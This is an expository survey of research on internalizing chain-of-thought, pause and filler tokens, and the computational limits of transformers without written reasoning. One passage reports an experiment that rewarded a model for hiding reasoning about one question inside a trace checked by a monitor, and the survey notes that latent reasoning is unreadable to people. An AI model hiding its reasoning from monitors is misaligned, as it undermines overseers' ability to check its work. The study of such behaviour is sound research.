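A model trained only on multiplication questions and answers tends to get stuck on a poor solution. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* by examining the internals of a model that had learned to multiply through implicit CoT. According to the University of Chicago's account of their work, *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, ordinary training on four-digit numbers gave less than 1% accuracy whether the model had 2 layers or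 12. A model has to store earlier results to get the later digits right, and ordinary training did not teach it to do that.

Two groups have since used a task called hidden parity to prove that gradual removal can get a model past such a dead end. Suppose a question consists of five random bits, and the answer is 1 if bits 1, 3 and 4 contain an odd number of ones. The model is not told which bits count. If it uses only bits 1 and 3, its output is correct half the time, no better than chance. Because a nearly correct rule scores the same as a useless one, training on answers alone gives the model no signal that it is getting closer to the right rule.

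The written steps for this problem are the parity of bit 1, then of bits 1 and 3, then of bits 1, 3 and 4. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) first train a model on all the steps. It has to output the parity of bit 1 right after the question, so it learns to use that bit. They then delete this step, and the first output becomes the parity of bits 1 and 3. The model already uses bit 1, so it only has to find bit 3, and a single missing bit is easy to find. After the next deletion, it only has to add bit 4 to output the final answer right after the question.

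Their proof covers a simplified transformer with one layer, whose output is

f(x) = σ(Σ_j W_j x_j),

where σ is 0 for even whole numbers and 1 for odd ones. For a question of d bits, the time needed for training grows only polynomially with d. Learning the same rule directly is computationally hard for methods that resemble gradient descent. The formula also reveals what the trained model does. It adds up all the bits that count in one go and checks whether the total is odd, so it doesn't repeat the written steps inside. The proof makes this easier than it would usually be, because σ is fixed in advance and the model only has to learn which bits to count.

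Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, showed that the written steps can be removed several at a time. They arrange the steps as a tree. With eight hidden bits, the first level combines the bits into four pairs, the second combines the pairs into two groups, and the third gives the answer. The standard curriculum would remove these seven steps in seven stages. Their version, Log-ICoT, removes a whole level at each stage, so it takes log₂ 8 = 3 stages. With 1,024 hidden bits, it would take 10 stages instead of 1,023.

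The saving depends on the task. Steps on the same level of the tree don't depend on one another, so a layer can compute them all in parallel, and the model needs one layer per level. A chain in which every step needs the one before has no such levels to remove. Huang and colleagues build the levels into the model by restricting each position to attend only to levels below its own. They also replace deleted steps with zeros instead of shortening the text, which leaves the model extra positions to compute in, much as filler tokens would.

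### Shortcuts that fail on unusual inputs

Tsilivis and colleagues also tested gradual removal on tasks that look serial. One is a counter that starts at some number, adds a series of inputs and returns to zero whenever it reaches n:

q_{t+1} = (q_t + σ_{t+1}) mod n.

With n = 7, a counter that starts at 3 and receives the inputs 5, 6 and 2 goes to 1, then 0, then 2. The written chain lists these values in order. A model could also skip the intermediate values by adding all four numbers in parallel to get 16, then taking the remainder after division by 7, which is also 2.

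The researchers trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on sequences of 15 to 25 inputs, and repeated each setting with 30 random seeds. Training with written steps worked, but training on answers alone failed. Gradual removal either worked almost perfectly or left the model at chance, and it sometimes worked even with a single layer. For the counter with n = 7, with the number of parameters fixed, making the model wider helped more than making it deeper, and models with 25 layers did poorly. Deep models should have had the advantage if they carried out one hidden step per layer, so this result suggests that the models found something closer to the shortcut.

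Models that wrote their steps handled sequences with unusually high or low input totals about as well as ordinary sequences. The internalized models became less accurate on the unusual sequences as more tokens were removed from the chain, even while their accuracy on ordinary ones stayed high. For n = 3 and n = 5, adding layers did not fix this.

Tsilivis and colleagues think the reason is that the internalized model has to take remainders of sums of many inputs, while the written version only combines two numbers at a time. The training data fits this explanation. The total of 25 random inputs between 0 and 6 is usually between about 55 and 95, so a model trained on these totals would have had few examples near 20 or 130. The written version's sums never exceed 12, so its training examples cover every case.

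Models failed to internalize counters with n = 11 and n = 13 more often than those with n = 14, 15 or 16, although written steps worked equally well for all of them. Tsilivis and colleagues connect this to prime numbers. A model can track a counter with n = 12 by separately tracking the remainders after division by 3 and by 4, and they prove that the width it needs grows with 3 + 4 = 7. A counter with n = 11 can't be split this way, so the width grows with 11. This plausibly explains most of the pattern, but not the result for n = 16. Since 16 is a power of a single prime, the same formula gives 16, which is more than for 11 or 13.

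The gradual schedule may be unnecessary. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained a model on chains of every length at once, with a hint in each example about how long the answer should be. The resulting model could either answer directly or write out all its steps, depending on the hint. When it wrote its steps, it did better on the unusual sequences, which the model trained by gradual removal did not. Deng and colleagues had suggested combining the two modes so that users could choose between speed and readable reasoning.

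### Other uses since 2024

Researchers have adopted the curriculum mainly for controlled experiments. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) uses it to estimate how many written steps an algorithm needs. The model first trains on the full chain, then on chains shortened by 8 tokens per stage until only 8 remain, with 16 epochs at each stage. The length at which accuracy starts to drop roughly indicates how much of the chain the model could do without.

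*On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025) applies a similar schedule to an artificial translation task, in which a text passes through several phrasebooks in turn. The model writes out every intermediate translation for the first 10% of training. Between 10% and 60%, a placeholder token replaces a steadily rising share of the written translations, reaching 100%. Because the placeholders keep the text the same length, the model has as many positions to compute in as before.

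*Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (2026) follows Coconut's staged curriculum to replace written steps with latent tokens in a system that answers questions about images. At stage s, these hidden vectors replace the first s blocks of reasoning, and the model still writes the later blocks and the answer as text.

### Competition mathematics

Multiplication, parity and counters all have short rules that determine every step, unlike the reasoning that developers most want to shorten. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 write long traces before they answer, and smaller models trained on those traces learn to do the same. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how these smaller models can reproduce long, unnecessary reasoning.

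Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Internalization Fails*, tested whether gradual removal could help. They took competition-level problems from a collection called NuminaMath 1.5, along with reasoning traces by two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The student was Qwen2.5-7B. They compared three ways to shorten its reasoning:

- Truncation, which trains the student on full traces and cuts off its reasoning after the first k tokens when it is in use.
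- Gradual shortening, which trims the teacher's traces step by step during training, in the style of Deng and colleagues.
- Direct distillation, which trains the student on shorter traces from the start.

They measured accuracy against the total number of tokens the student wrote, including everything after the reasoning. This mattered for truncation because when they cut the reasoning short, the student wrote more text afterwards, which undid much of the reduction. Counting only the reasoning tokens would have made the method look better than it was.

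Gradually shortening the reasoning traces brought little benefit. Heddaya and colleagues conclude that curricula that work on simple tasks do not transfer to complex reasoning, and they cite the length and diversity of the traces as reasons.

The best trade-off came from direct distillation on the clean solution that a model like DeepSeek-R1 writes for the reader after it finishes reasoning. Heddaya and colleagues call this text "post-think". It is shorter and tidier than the full trace, but it still keeps the reasoning in writing. Students trained on it did better than students trained on any other shortened target, including general-purpose summaries of the same length.

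Masked self-distillation may sometimes do the same. Kalwar and colleagues found that on GSM8K, the student's output shortened about as much when none of the trace was hidden as when 70% was. They attribute this to the reverse KL loss, which can lead a student to settle on one way of answering, and that way may happen to be short. In that case the student has dropped words the teacher did not need, without internalizing any reasoning.

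### Why varied traces are harder to remove

In multiplication, the chain of thought has the same layout in every problem of a given size. If the developer deletes the first eight tokens, the model has to do the same hidden calculation each time, and it has hundreds of thousands of examples to learn from. In a competition problem, the first eight tokens might restate the question, introduce a variable or begin an approach that fails. The hidden calculation needed to replace them therefore differs between examples, and sometimes none is needed.

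The multiplication question also determines every token in the chain, so once the model can calculate the deleted part, it can predict the rest with certainty. This isn't true even of the simple word problem about Asumi's books, where the chain could be either 30 + 25 = 55 or 25 + 30 = 55. If the curriculum deletes the first number and the plus sign, the remaining text begins with 25 in the first case and 30 in the second, and the model can't tell from the question which to predict. If the first number were still visible, the model could infer the second from it.

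Long traces contain many more choices of this kind, such as which method to try and when to abandon it, and later parts of the trace depend on them. After enough deletions, the model may be training on the correction of a mistake that it never saw, and it cannot work out from the question which mistake the teacher made.

The deletion schedule is another obstacle. Deng and colleagues list the amount of compute training takes as a limitation, since every deletion requires more fine-tuning. At 8 tokens per epoch, removing a trace of 8,000 tokens would take 1,000 passes through the data. Larger deletions would save time, but on seven-digit multiplication even 16 tokens per epoch was too fast. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem for parity because they know in advance which steps form a level. Nobody knows this in advance for a trace in which a model explores a problem and changes course.

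Competition traces are long and varied, so the experiment by Heddaya and colleagues cannot show whether length or variety does more harm. The GSM8K results suggest that variety matters by itself, because the models lost accuracy even though those chains were very short. But word problems, unlike multiplication, require the model to understand a story before calculating, so the comparison is only suggestive.

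Some of the difficulty may come from the problems themselves, not from how their solutions are written. A model can do much of the work for multiplication, parity and counters in parallel, while a competition problem may need more serial steps than the model's layers can perform.

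## Training models to use pause tokens and dots

When gradual removal deletes a written step, the model also loses the computation it could do at that step's token positions. Pause and filler tokens keep the positions without the written content, so the model can still use them for parallel computation. But it has to learn to do so, and two early studies, one with pauses and one with dots, reached different conclusions about what the training must contain.

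### Pauses scattered through ordinary text

In earlier experiments, adding dots after the questions given to an existing model did not improve its performance. Goyal and colleagues suspected that the model had never learned to use a delay, so they introduced delays during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They used a special pause token instead of dots because a full stop already has a meaning in written language, and the model might confuse that meaning with the delay.

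In finetuning on a task, the obvious place for pauses is between the question and the answer. Because every token in ordinary text is both an input and a prediction target, there is no equivalent place, so Goyal and colleagues inserted pauses at random, filling 10% of the 2,048 positions in each training sequence. They trimmed the lengthened text back to 2,048 tokens and trained every model on 200 billion tokens, so the models with pauses were trained on about 10% less real text.

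Suppose a sequence reads "The cat sat on ◦ ◦ the mat", where ◦ is the pause token. After "on", the next token is a pause, and after the first pause it is another pause. Training skips the model's predictions at these two positions. After the second pause the next token is "the", and this prediction counts. For a sequence p₁, p₂, … the loss is

L = −Σ_{k ∉ S} log P(p_{k+1} | p₁, …, p_k), where S = {k : p_{k+1} is a pause}.

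The model therefore learns to use the hidden states at the pause positions if they help it predict "the", but it doesn't learn to write pauses.

For finetuning, the researchers put 10 or 50 pause tokens after each question and computed the loss only on the answer. At inference, they added the same number of pause tokens and ignored the model's output until the last pause token.

### What the pauses gained

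Goyal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters in four ways, with pause tokens in both pretraining and finetuning, in only one of them, or in neither. The table shows six of their nine tasks. GSM8K scores are accuracy, and the rest are exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer. Where finetuning included pause tokens, the table gives the better of the results with 10 and 50 tokens.

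| Task | No pauses | Finetuning only | Pretraining only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
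| Web Questions (facts) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |

The model trained with pauses in both stages outscored the one with standard training on eight of the nine tasks. Goyal and colleagues report a gain of 18 points on SQuAD, although the scores in their table differ by 19.5. The score on CommonSenseQA rose by 8 points. The score on GSM8K, the only task that requires several steps of reasoning, rose by 1 point, and scores on that task varied by 0.5 to 0.9 points between runs. The pauses seem to have helped more with reading comprehension than with reasoning. The researchers suggest that extra positions let the model spread its attention more finely over a passage.

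Adding pauses only in finetuning had a weak effect. Performance improved on about five tasks, mostly by a small amount, and fell slightly on GSM8K. The researchers conjecture that standard pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, and that a short finetuning run does not undo this bias. This limits the method's practical use, because few developers can afford to repeat pretraining.

The model trained with pauses only in pretraining answers without any delay, so its results show whether pretraining with pauses improves the model by itself. It improved clearly on only two tasks, neither of which is in the table. Most of the benefit must therefore come from the computation during the delay.

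Ten pauses after a 100-token question add about as much computation as two extra layers would in this 24-layer model. Goyal and colleagues argue that two more layers would not have raised the model's SQuAD score by 18 points. They base this on general experience with larger models and did not train a deeper model to compare.

The best number of pauses depended on the task. On GSM8K, 10 worked best, and with 50 the score fell almost to the level of standard training. SQuAD scores were higher with 50 than with 10. A model finetuned with 10 pauses still beat standard training when given only 5 at inference. With no pauses at inference, the model trained with them in both pretraining and finetuning did drastically worse.

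Pauses placed before the question helped less than pauses placed after it, raising the SQuAD score to 44.0% rather than 55.9%. The earlier pauses probably helped only because this model, unlike most, attended to the question in both directions during finetuning, so they could draw on the text that followed.

A smaller model with 130 million parameters gained on six tasks, but not on SQuAD. The researchers had thought a small model might benefit more, since it needs extra capacity more. They now suspect it has too few parameters to do many different things at the extra positions.

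### Dots in place of a whole chain

Goyal and colleagues did not try to replace written reasoning. Pfau and colleagues did, on a problem that they chose because it is too large for one pass of a small model but splits easily into independent parts. The problem, called 3SUM, gives the model a list of vectors x₁, …, x_n whose entries are single digits. The model has to decide whether any three different vectors satisfy

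x_i + x_j + x_k = 0 (mod 10)

in every digit. Their example has four vectors, A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. For B, C and D the first digits add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and the second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. Both leave 0 after division by 10, so the answer is "True".

A chain of thought for this problem adds up every pair of vectors in a fixed order. The model can then look for a third vector that completes each sum.

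| Pair | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 74 | 28 | 83 | 37 | 90 |
| Vector needed | 99 | 36 | 82 | 27 | 73 | 10 |
| Match | none | none | none | D | C | B |

No column depends on another. If six dots replace the six sums, the model can use the hidden state above each dot to add one pair in one layer and search for the missing vector in the next. At the position that produces the answer, it then checks whether there was a match at any dot. Without the dots, the model has to process all the pairs at the few positions of the question.

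The researchers trained a 4-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million examples. Half the examples contained the written sums and half had dots in their place. They trained other models to answer immediately, using five times as many training steps. With six vectors of three digits, both kinds of model learned the task. With twelve vectors, the model with dots got 100% right and the model without them got 66%, which is close to what guessing would get.

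To check that the model was using the dots to compute its answer, the researchers took a model trained on 14 vectors, froze all but its last attention layer, and retrained that layer with fewer dots available. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of them. This is plausible for a model that adds up pairs, since 14 vectors form 91 pairs, about half the 184 dots used in training.

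In the second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts the pairs of numbers that add up to zero modulo 10. This would be easy in a single pass, so the researchers disguised the input. For example, the inputs 3, 7, 4 and 6 contain two such pairs, 3 + 7 and 4 + 6. A key shifts them by 2, 5, 1 and 9, so the model receives 5, 2, 5 and 5. The input identifies the key, one of ten possibilities, only after these numbers. Their positions cannot attend to it, so the model has to recover the original numbers at later positions.

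For this task, the filler was the disguised input repeated with dots in between. The model reached 94% with filler, 95% with written steps and 79% with neither. These are the best of five runs, which varied a lot. The 79% is only slightly above the roughly 75% that a model can reach using only how common each count is.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, similarly found that two-layer transformers learned parity with pause tokens but apparently could not learn it without them.

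### The written examples had to be parallel

Pfau and colleagues' most informative results are from failed training runs. In one test, they removed the written sums and trained only on questions, dots and answers. On questions with 14 vectors, all three runs stayed at about 71% accuracy, no better than answering immediately. The architecture could solve the task, but training on the answers alone did not teach the model how. CODI likewise gained little from six latent tokens when it had no guidance on how to use them.

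The other test kept written steps but changed their form. The new chains dropped an approach as soon as it failed, as people usually do, rather than working through every pair in order. They checked a triple's second digits only if its first digits worked. For example, suppose A = 15, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. The chain starts with A, B and C because their first digits add up to 10. Their second digits add up to 12, which is 2 modulo 10, so this triple fails. The chain then moves on to B, C and D, where both digits work.

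Pfau and colleagues call such a chain instance-adaptive. In eight of nine runs, training on a mixture of these chains and dots failed to teach the model to use the dots. The ninth model scored above 95% on ten vectors, but it still scored 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it was barely using them.

The difference probably arises because the same weights process both kinds of example. When the model learns to write the sum of B and C, it learns to fetch those two vectors at a given position and add them. It can do the same when that position holds a dot, because everything it needs is in the question. In an instance-adaptive chain, a step depends on earlier results the model has written down. A row of dots doesn't contain those results, so the model can't apply what it learned.

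### Whether ordinary training would teach the skill

Both studies suggest that standard training at the time did not prepare a model to use meaningless tokens, but they differ on what was missing. Goyal and colleagues' model learned to use pauses from ordinary web text, without worked solutions, which suggests that it had lacked exposure to delays. Pfau and colleagues' results suggest that a model needs to train on written steps of a particular kind.

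The two findings can be reconciled by considering how much training signal a model gets from partial progress. Pretraining contained roughly 20 billion pause tokens, and reading the context a little better often makes the real tokens after them easier to predict, so partial progress lowers the loss. In 3SUM the answer is only true or false, and a model that checks a few of the pairs scores little better than one that checks none. Hidden parity has the same difficulty, and there too training needed written steps to overcome it.

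Pfau and colleagues therefore expect the skill to emerge in large models if natural text contains enough problems that split into parallel parts, and enough written solutions that show the split. Most human reasoning looks more like the instance-adaptive chains, which would make this less likely. But the paper's evidence comes from one very small model on artificial tasks, and its findings have not carried over well to larger models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) and *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) both found that recent models gain from filler without being trained to use it.

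### Delays that the model controls

Later work has also weakened the conclusion that pretraining must include pauses from the start. *Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, 2025) finetuned Google's pretrained Gemma models with up to three pauses after every token of text. The pauses helped even with the older training loss.

They also changed the loss. In the older method, a model that could predict the next word at once must still hold its answer until the last pause, and it never learns to tell when a delay is useful. Galashov and colleagues gave the model an extra output that means "don't know". If the model chooses it, the next pause gives it another step. Let d_i be the probability of "don't know" at step i, t_i the probability of the correct token at that step, and M the number of steps allowed. The new loss is

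L = −log Σ_i (1 − d_i) (d₁ d₂ ⋯ d_{i−1}) t_i, with d_M = 0.

The sum is the probability that the model outputs the correct token. Suppose the model can pause once, and the correct token has a probability of 0.2 before the pause and 0.8 after it. If the model waits with probability 0.9, the sum is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. Training will push it to wait more often, since that raises the sum. If the correct token is already as likely before the pause as after it, waiting doesn't raise the sum. The older loss, −log t_M, depends only on the last step.

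On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, ordinary finetuning gave a perplexity of 10.67 on web text, where perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token and lower is better. Adding three pauses lowered it to 10.36 with the older loss and 10.13 with the new one. After further finetuning on GSM8K, the model scored 47.6% on that test without pauses, 53.2% with the older loss and 53.9% with the new one, so nearly all of the gain there came from having pauses rather than from control over them.

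The trained model paused little after "didn" or "wasn", where the rest of the word is obvious, and longer after plural nouns such as "students", where many different words could come next.

Galashov and colleagues think their finetuning worked because they made the pauses more regular. In pretraining, Goyal and colleagues had inserted pauses rarely and at random, using the same token each time. Galashov and colleagues insert pauses after every token, and use a different pause token for the first, second and third pause. The kind of finetuning probably also mattered. Goyal and colleagues finetuned directly on small sets of questions, while Galashov and colleagues first finetuned on a large body of web text, about 13 billion tokens in some experiments. This is closer to a second round of pretraining, and it gives the model far more training with pauses.

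On GSM8K these models still wrote out their reasoning, with pauses between the words. The pauses did not replace any of the readable steps.

### Where to put the pauses

Other groups have kept to short finetuning runs and looked for better places to pause. *Learning to Insert [PAUSE] Tokens for Better Reasoning* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) puts pauses where the model is least certain. Its method, DIT, runs the model over a worked solution and inserts a pause before each of the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability. It then trains the model on the result, again skipping the loss on the pauses. In a problem about fabric, two of the four pauses come just before a number, one before a new line and one before the word "is".

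Across three models and three sets of maths and programming problems, DIT came first or tied for first in six of nine comparisons with ordinary finetuning and three other pause placements. The clearest gains were on the oldest model, Phi-2, whose accuracy on GSM8K rose from 51.6% to 56.3%. DIT made almost no difference on Phi-3 Mini. Putting a pause after every word did badly nearly everywhere, and lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice maths problems from 71% to 19%.

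The researchers attribute these gains to how pauses affect training, not to extra thinking time. A pause before a difficult token makes that token even harder to predict during training, which raises the loss there, so the model learns more from its hardest tokens.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) go further in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, treating pauses mainly as a way to limit forgetting. They trained a small transformer on one family of number sequences until it was over 99% accurate, then on a second family. Without pauses, its loss on the first family rose to about 6. With a pause after every token in the second round, the loss rose to about 1.5, and both versions learned the second family equally well.

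Their method for language models puts a pause at the end of each reasoning step or line of code. Normally the model predicts the first word of the next step from the hidden state at the full stop, and finetuning adjusts that state to improve the prediction. With a pause added, the model predicts the word from the pause instead, so the hidden state at the full stop changes less. The table gives their comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, with the same number of pauses each time. Scores are averages over five maths tests and four programming tests.

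| Position of the pauses | Maths (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 51.4 | 65.2 |
| After the question | 50.5 | 66.6 |
| At random | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| Before the least likely tokens (DIT) | 46.4 | 66.9 |
| Between steps | 53.9 | 67.7 |
| Between steps, with the model trained to write them | 51.3 | 64.9 |

The advantage in maths is uncertain because it depends heavily on AMC23, a competition test so small that one question changes the score by 2.5 points. Without that test, pauses between steps would beat ordinary finetuning by 0.6 points instead of 2.5. DIT did best in most comparisons in the paper that introduced it, but it is the worst choice for maths here. The two papers used different models and data, and their results do not establish where pauses should go.

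Pause training can improve a model without adding any hidden computation when the model is used. Kim and colleagues also tried their method with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts. The model wrote these attempts without pauses, and the researchers inserted pauses only when computing the update to its weights. Average accuracy still rose by 1.3 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.4 points at 4 billion. This kind of pause training is fairly harmless for anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning, since the model still writes out its steps.

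In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, training the model to write the pauses removed the benefit (last row of the table). *Think in Sentences* (Liu, Li and Xu, 2026) also marks the ends of sentences and trains the model to produce the markers, but it reports improvements, both from finetuning and from examples in the prompt, in models from 7 billion parameters up to DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 600 billion. *Pause-Tuning for Long-Context Comprehension* (2025) uses pauses for a different purpose, placing one after each paragraph of a long document so that the model attends more evenly to all of it.

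*Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains a model to use a set of special abstract tokens as its reasoning trace. Unlike pauses, which are all identical and carry no message, these tokens are meant to hold information that the model can use later, though a person reading them would learn nothing. If the model chooses each token as it goes, the tokens also carry information from its top layer back to the bottom, which pauses do not.

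### Training a large model to use filler

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether training can improve a large model's use of filler tokens. They chose Qwen3-235B, which without such training benefits from filler in only a narrow range of settings.

Claude Opus 4.5 gets more arithmetic problems right when filler precedes its answer, so the researchers first tried to train Qwen to imitate it by finetuning on Claude's filler sequences and answers. Qwen learned to reproduce the sequences and got better at the problems, but it did equally well without the filler. The result was the same whether the filler was counting or dots, whether the loss covered the whole output or only the answer, and when they trained only on problems that Claude had solved. Their explanation was that whatever Claude computes during the filler happens in its hidden states, so the text contains no trace of it for another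 model to copy.

They then used reinforcement learning on four-digit multiplication. The model could write filler of its choice before each answer, and it got a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Only the answer's tokens contributed to the loss, so nothing rewarded one kind of filler directly. Even so, within about 30 steps the model had settled on the names of colours and fruits and the words of the NATO alphabet, such as "alpha" and "bravo".

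These preferences were of little use. Over a 114-step run, accuracy without filler or examples rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, so the model learned to multiply better. But on 10,000 test problems it scored 73.6% with filler and 73.2% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. (These scores are higher because the test prompts included examples.) Similarly, in the dots-only runs of Pfau and colleagues, correct answers alone did not teach a model to use extra positions. Neither of the new experiments tried the method that had worked for them, a mixture of filler and written steps that can run in parallel.

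In the last set of experiments, the researchers tested whether a model would hide reasoning about one question inside readable reasoning about another. They gave it two questions at once and let it write a trace for each, r₁ and r₂. The reward was 1 for a correct second answer, minus the second trace's share of the total length, |r₂| / (|r₁| + |r₂|). A monitor checked the first trace for reasoning about the second question. The model reduced the second trace's share by padding the first trace with long-winded reasoning about the first question, rather than by solving the second question silently while writing the first trace. Deleting the first trace did not change the accuracy of the second answers, but deleting the second trace lowered it.

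## What filler and pause tokens can and cannot compute

Failed training runs don't rule out that a better-trained model could do more with filler tokens. But regardless of training, the way a transformer passes information between positions limits how long a chain of reasoning it can carry out over them without writing out the steps.

### A chain of lookups in twelve layers

A transformer with L layers can perform at most about L dependent steps before it produces a token, because a step that uses an earlier step's result must happen in a later layer.

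Suppose a prompt lists who keeps each of 100 people's spare keys. Ben has Ana's, Cleo has Ben's, and so on. The model has to name the person 40 steps along this chain from Ana. A 12-layer model that does one lookup per layer finds Ben in layer 1, Cleo in layer 2 and the person 12 steps from Ana in layer 12, where it runs out of layers.

If 1,000 dots follow the question, the model computes 12,000 more hidden states. Any dot can also start from Ana, but at layer 5 it has reached only the fifth name, like every other position. A later position can't read that name until layer 6, where it can use it for the sixth lookup, so the model still stops at the twelfth name.

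If the model can write, it writes the twelfth name and starts again from there at layer 1. It then writes the 24th and 36th names, and the next pass reaches the 40th. With 1,000 written names, the model could follow a chain of about 12,000 steps.

Latent tokens provide the same path from the top layer back to the bottom, so three of them would also be enough, but nobody could read the names. A looped transformer provides this path without extra tokens by running the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, so four passes through the 12 layers allow 48 lookups.

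### How dots can shorten the chain

This count assumes that the model follows the chain one person at a time, but dots make a faster method possible. In layer 1, a block of 100 dots can look up who is one step ahead of each of the 100 people. In layer 2, another block can combine these results to find who is two steps ahead of each person. The next layers reach 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. Since 40 = 32 + 8, the final position can look up who is 8 steps ahead of Ana, then who is 32 steps ahead of that person, and have the answer by layer 7.

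A dot can attend only to earlier positions, so each doubling needs a new block of dots, and the method uses 600 in total. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) use blocks in much the same way in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*. They show that, with one block of padding per layer, a model whose positions attend only to earlier positions can simulate one whose positions attend to the whole text.

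The dots let the model replace 40 dependent steps with about seven, without lengthening any path through the model. Other problems have similar shortcuts. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can decide whether two points in a network are connected if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* extends this result to several graph problems and argues that these problems can't be solved with much less depth if a well-known conjecture is true.

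Doubling works here because the prompt contains the whole table. It could also work for repeatedly squaring a number and taking the remainder after division by 77, using a table of 77 entries. If a 300-digit number replaced 77, the table would need about 10³⁰⁰ entries, and some cryptographic schemes rely on the assumption that no other shortcut exists for anyone who doesn't know the number's factors. Filler would be of little use for a long chain of such squarings.

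### What fits in TC0

Complexity theorists study parallel computation with circuits, in which simple gates pass results forward to other gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n³.

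Parity shows how much a shallow circuit can do. For five bits, the first layer has five gates, and gate t_j outputs 1 if the input contains at least j ones. The circuit then computes

t₁ − t₂ + t₃ − t₄ + t₅.

With three ones in the input, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the count is odd. With four ones, the sum is 0, so the count is even. A longer input needs more gates in the first layer but no extra layers.

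TC0 also contains addition, multiplication and sorting. It probably does not contain the problems of applying a long series of permutations in order or deciding whether two points in a network are connected. The spare-key puzzle is a simple case of the network problem if the table and the chain can be any length. These exclusions rest on conjectures that the papers here assume.

Earlier work had shown that a threshold circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can simulate a single forward pass of a transformer. Pfau and colleagues explain why filler doesn't change this. Suppose simulating the model on N tokens takes N² gates. If n² dots follow a question of n tokens, N is about n², so the circuit needs about n⁴ gates. Its size is still polynomial in n, and its depth stays the same. So a model with polynomially many dots still cannot solve any problem outside TC0.

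Written tokens can let a transformer solve more problems. With polynomially many of them, it can solve every problem in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

### One dot for each combination

Filler may still help with some problems inside TC0. Pfau and colleagues describe these problems with quantifiers, the phrases "there is" and "for every" in a logical formula. Their 3SUM problem nests three quantifiers because it asks whether there is an i, a j and a k for which x_i + x_j + x_k = 0. For an input of length n, one attention layer makes about n² pairwise comparisons, but there are about n³ triples to check. They therefore expect that a single pass without filler cannot solve 3SUM for long inputs.

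With n^k dots for n positions, a model can assign one dot to each combination of k positions and check them all at once. For 12 vectors and k = 3, that is 12³ = 1,728 dots, counting repeats and different orders. In the experiments, one dot for each pair was enough.

To use this method, a model must work out from a dot's position which combination the dot represents. Pfau and colleagues were unsure whether standard ways of encoding position allow this in general. They also left open whether padded transformers can solve every problem in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that they can.

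The proof turns a formula into a transformer. For example, the formula could be the rule "for every position i there is a different position j with the same letter", applied to the text "abab". The text has four positions, so there are 4² = 16 pairs (i, j), and the model gets 16 padding tokens, one per pair.

1. Each token looks up its two letters and stores 1 if they match and the positions differ, and 0 otherwise.
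2. To test "there is a j", each token averages the stored values of the four tokens with the same i. Every letter in "abab" has one match, so each average is 1/4. Any average above 1/8 means that at least one j works, and the token stores 1.
3. To test "for every i", each token averages the new values over the four tokens with the same j. The average is 1, and anything above 7/8 means that no i failed.

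For "abac", the b and c have no match, so the final average is 1/2 and the model correctly rejects the text. A formula with more nesting needs more layers, and one with more variables needs more padding. The logic that defines TC0 also has a majority quantifier, which a model can test by comparing an average with 1/2.

### What the proofs assume

Merrill and Sabharwal's model is slightly idealised. Each attention head uses only the highest-scoring position, or the average of those tied for highest, whereas real attention gives every position some weight. They note that a trained model can approximate this idealised attention at any given length, but that the approximation breaks down on longer texts. They also let the number of bits in each stored value grow with the logarithm of the input length.

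London and Kanade use ordinary softmax attention and directly compare models with and without pause tokens. In their construction, each pause token stands for a gate in a circuit or a wire between two gates. One transformer layer copies the outputs of earlier gates to the wires, and the next layer combines the wires at each gate. The positional encodings contain the circuit's wiring diagram, so a designer has to know the circuit in advance.

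Their strict separation applies to models with constant precision, in which the number of bits per value never grows. With polynomially many pauses, such models can compute exactly AC0, which is smaller than TC0 and allows only AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit whose size is some fixed power of n can simulate a model without pauses, so that model can't solve the problems in AC0 that need larger circuits.

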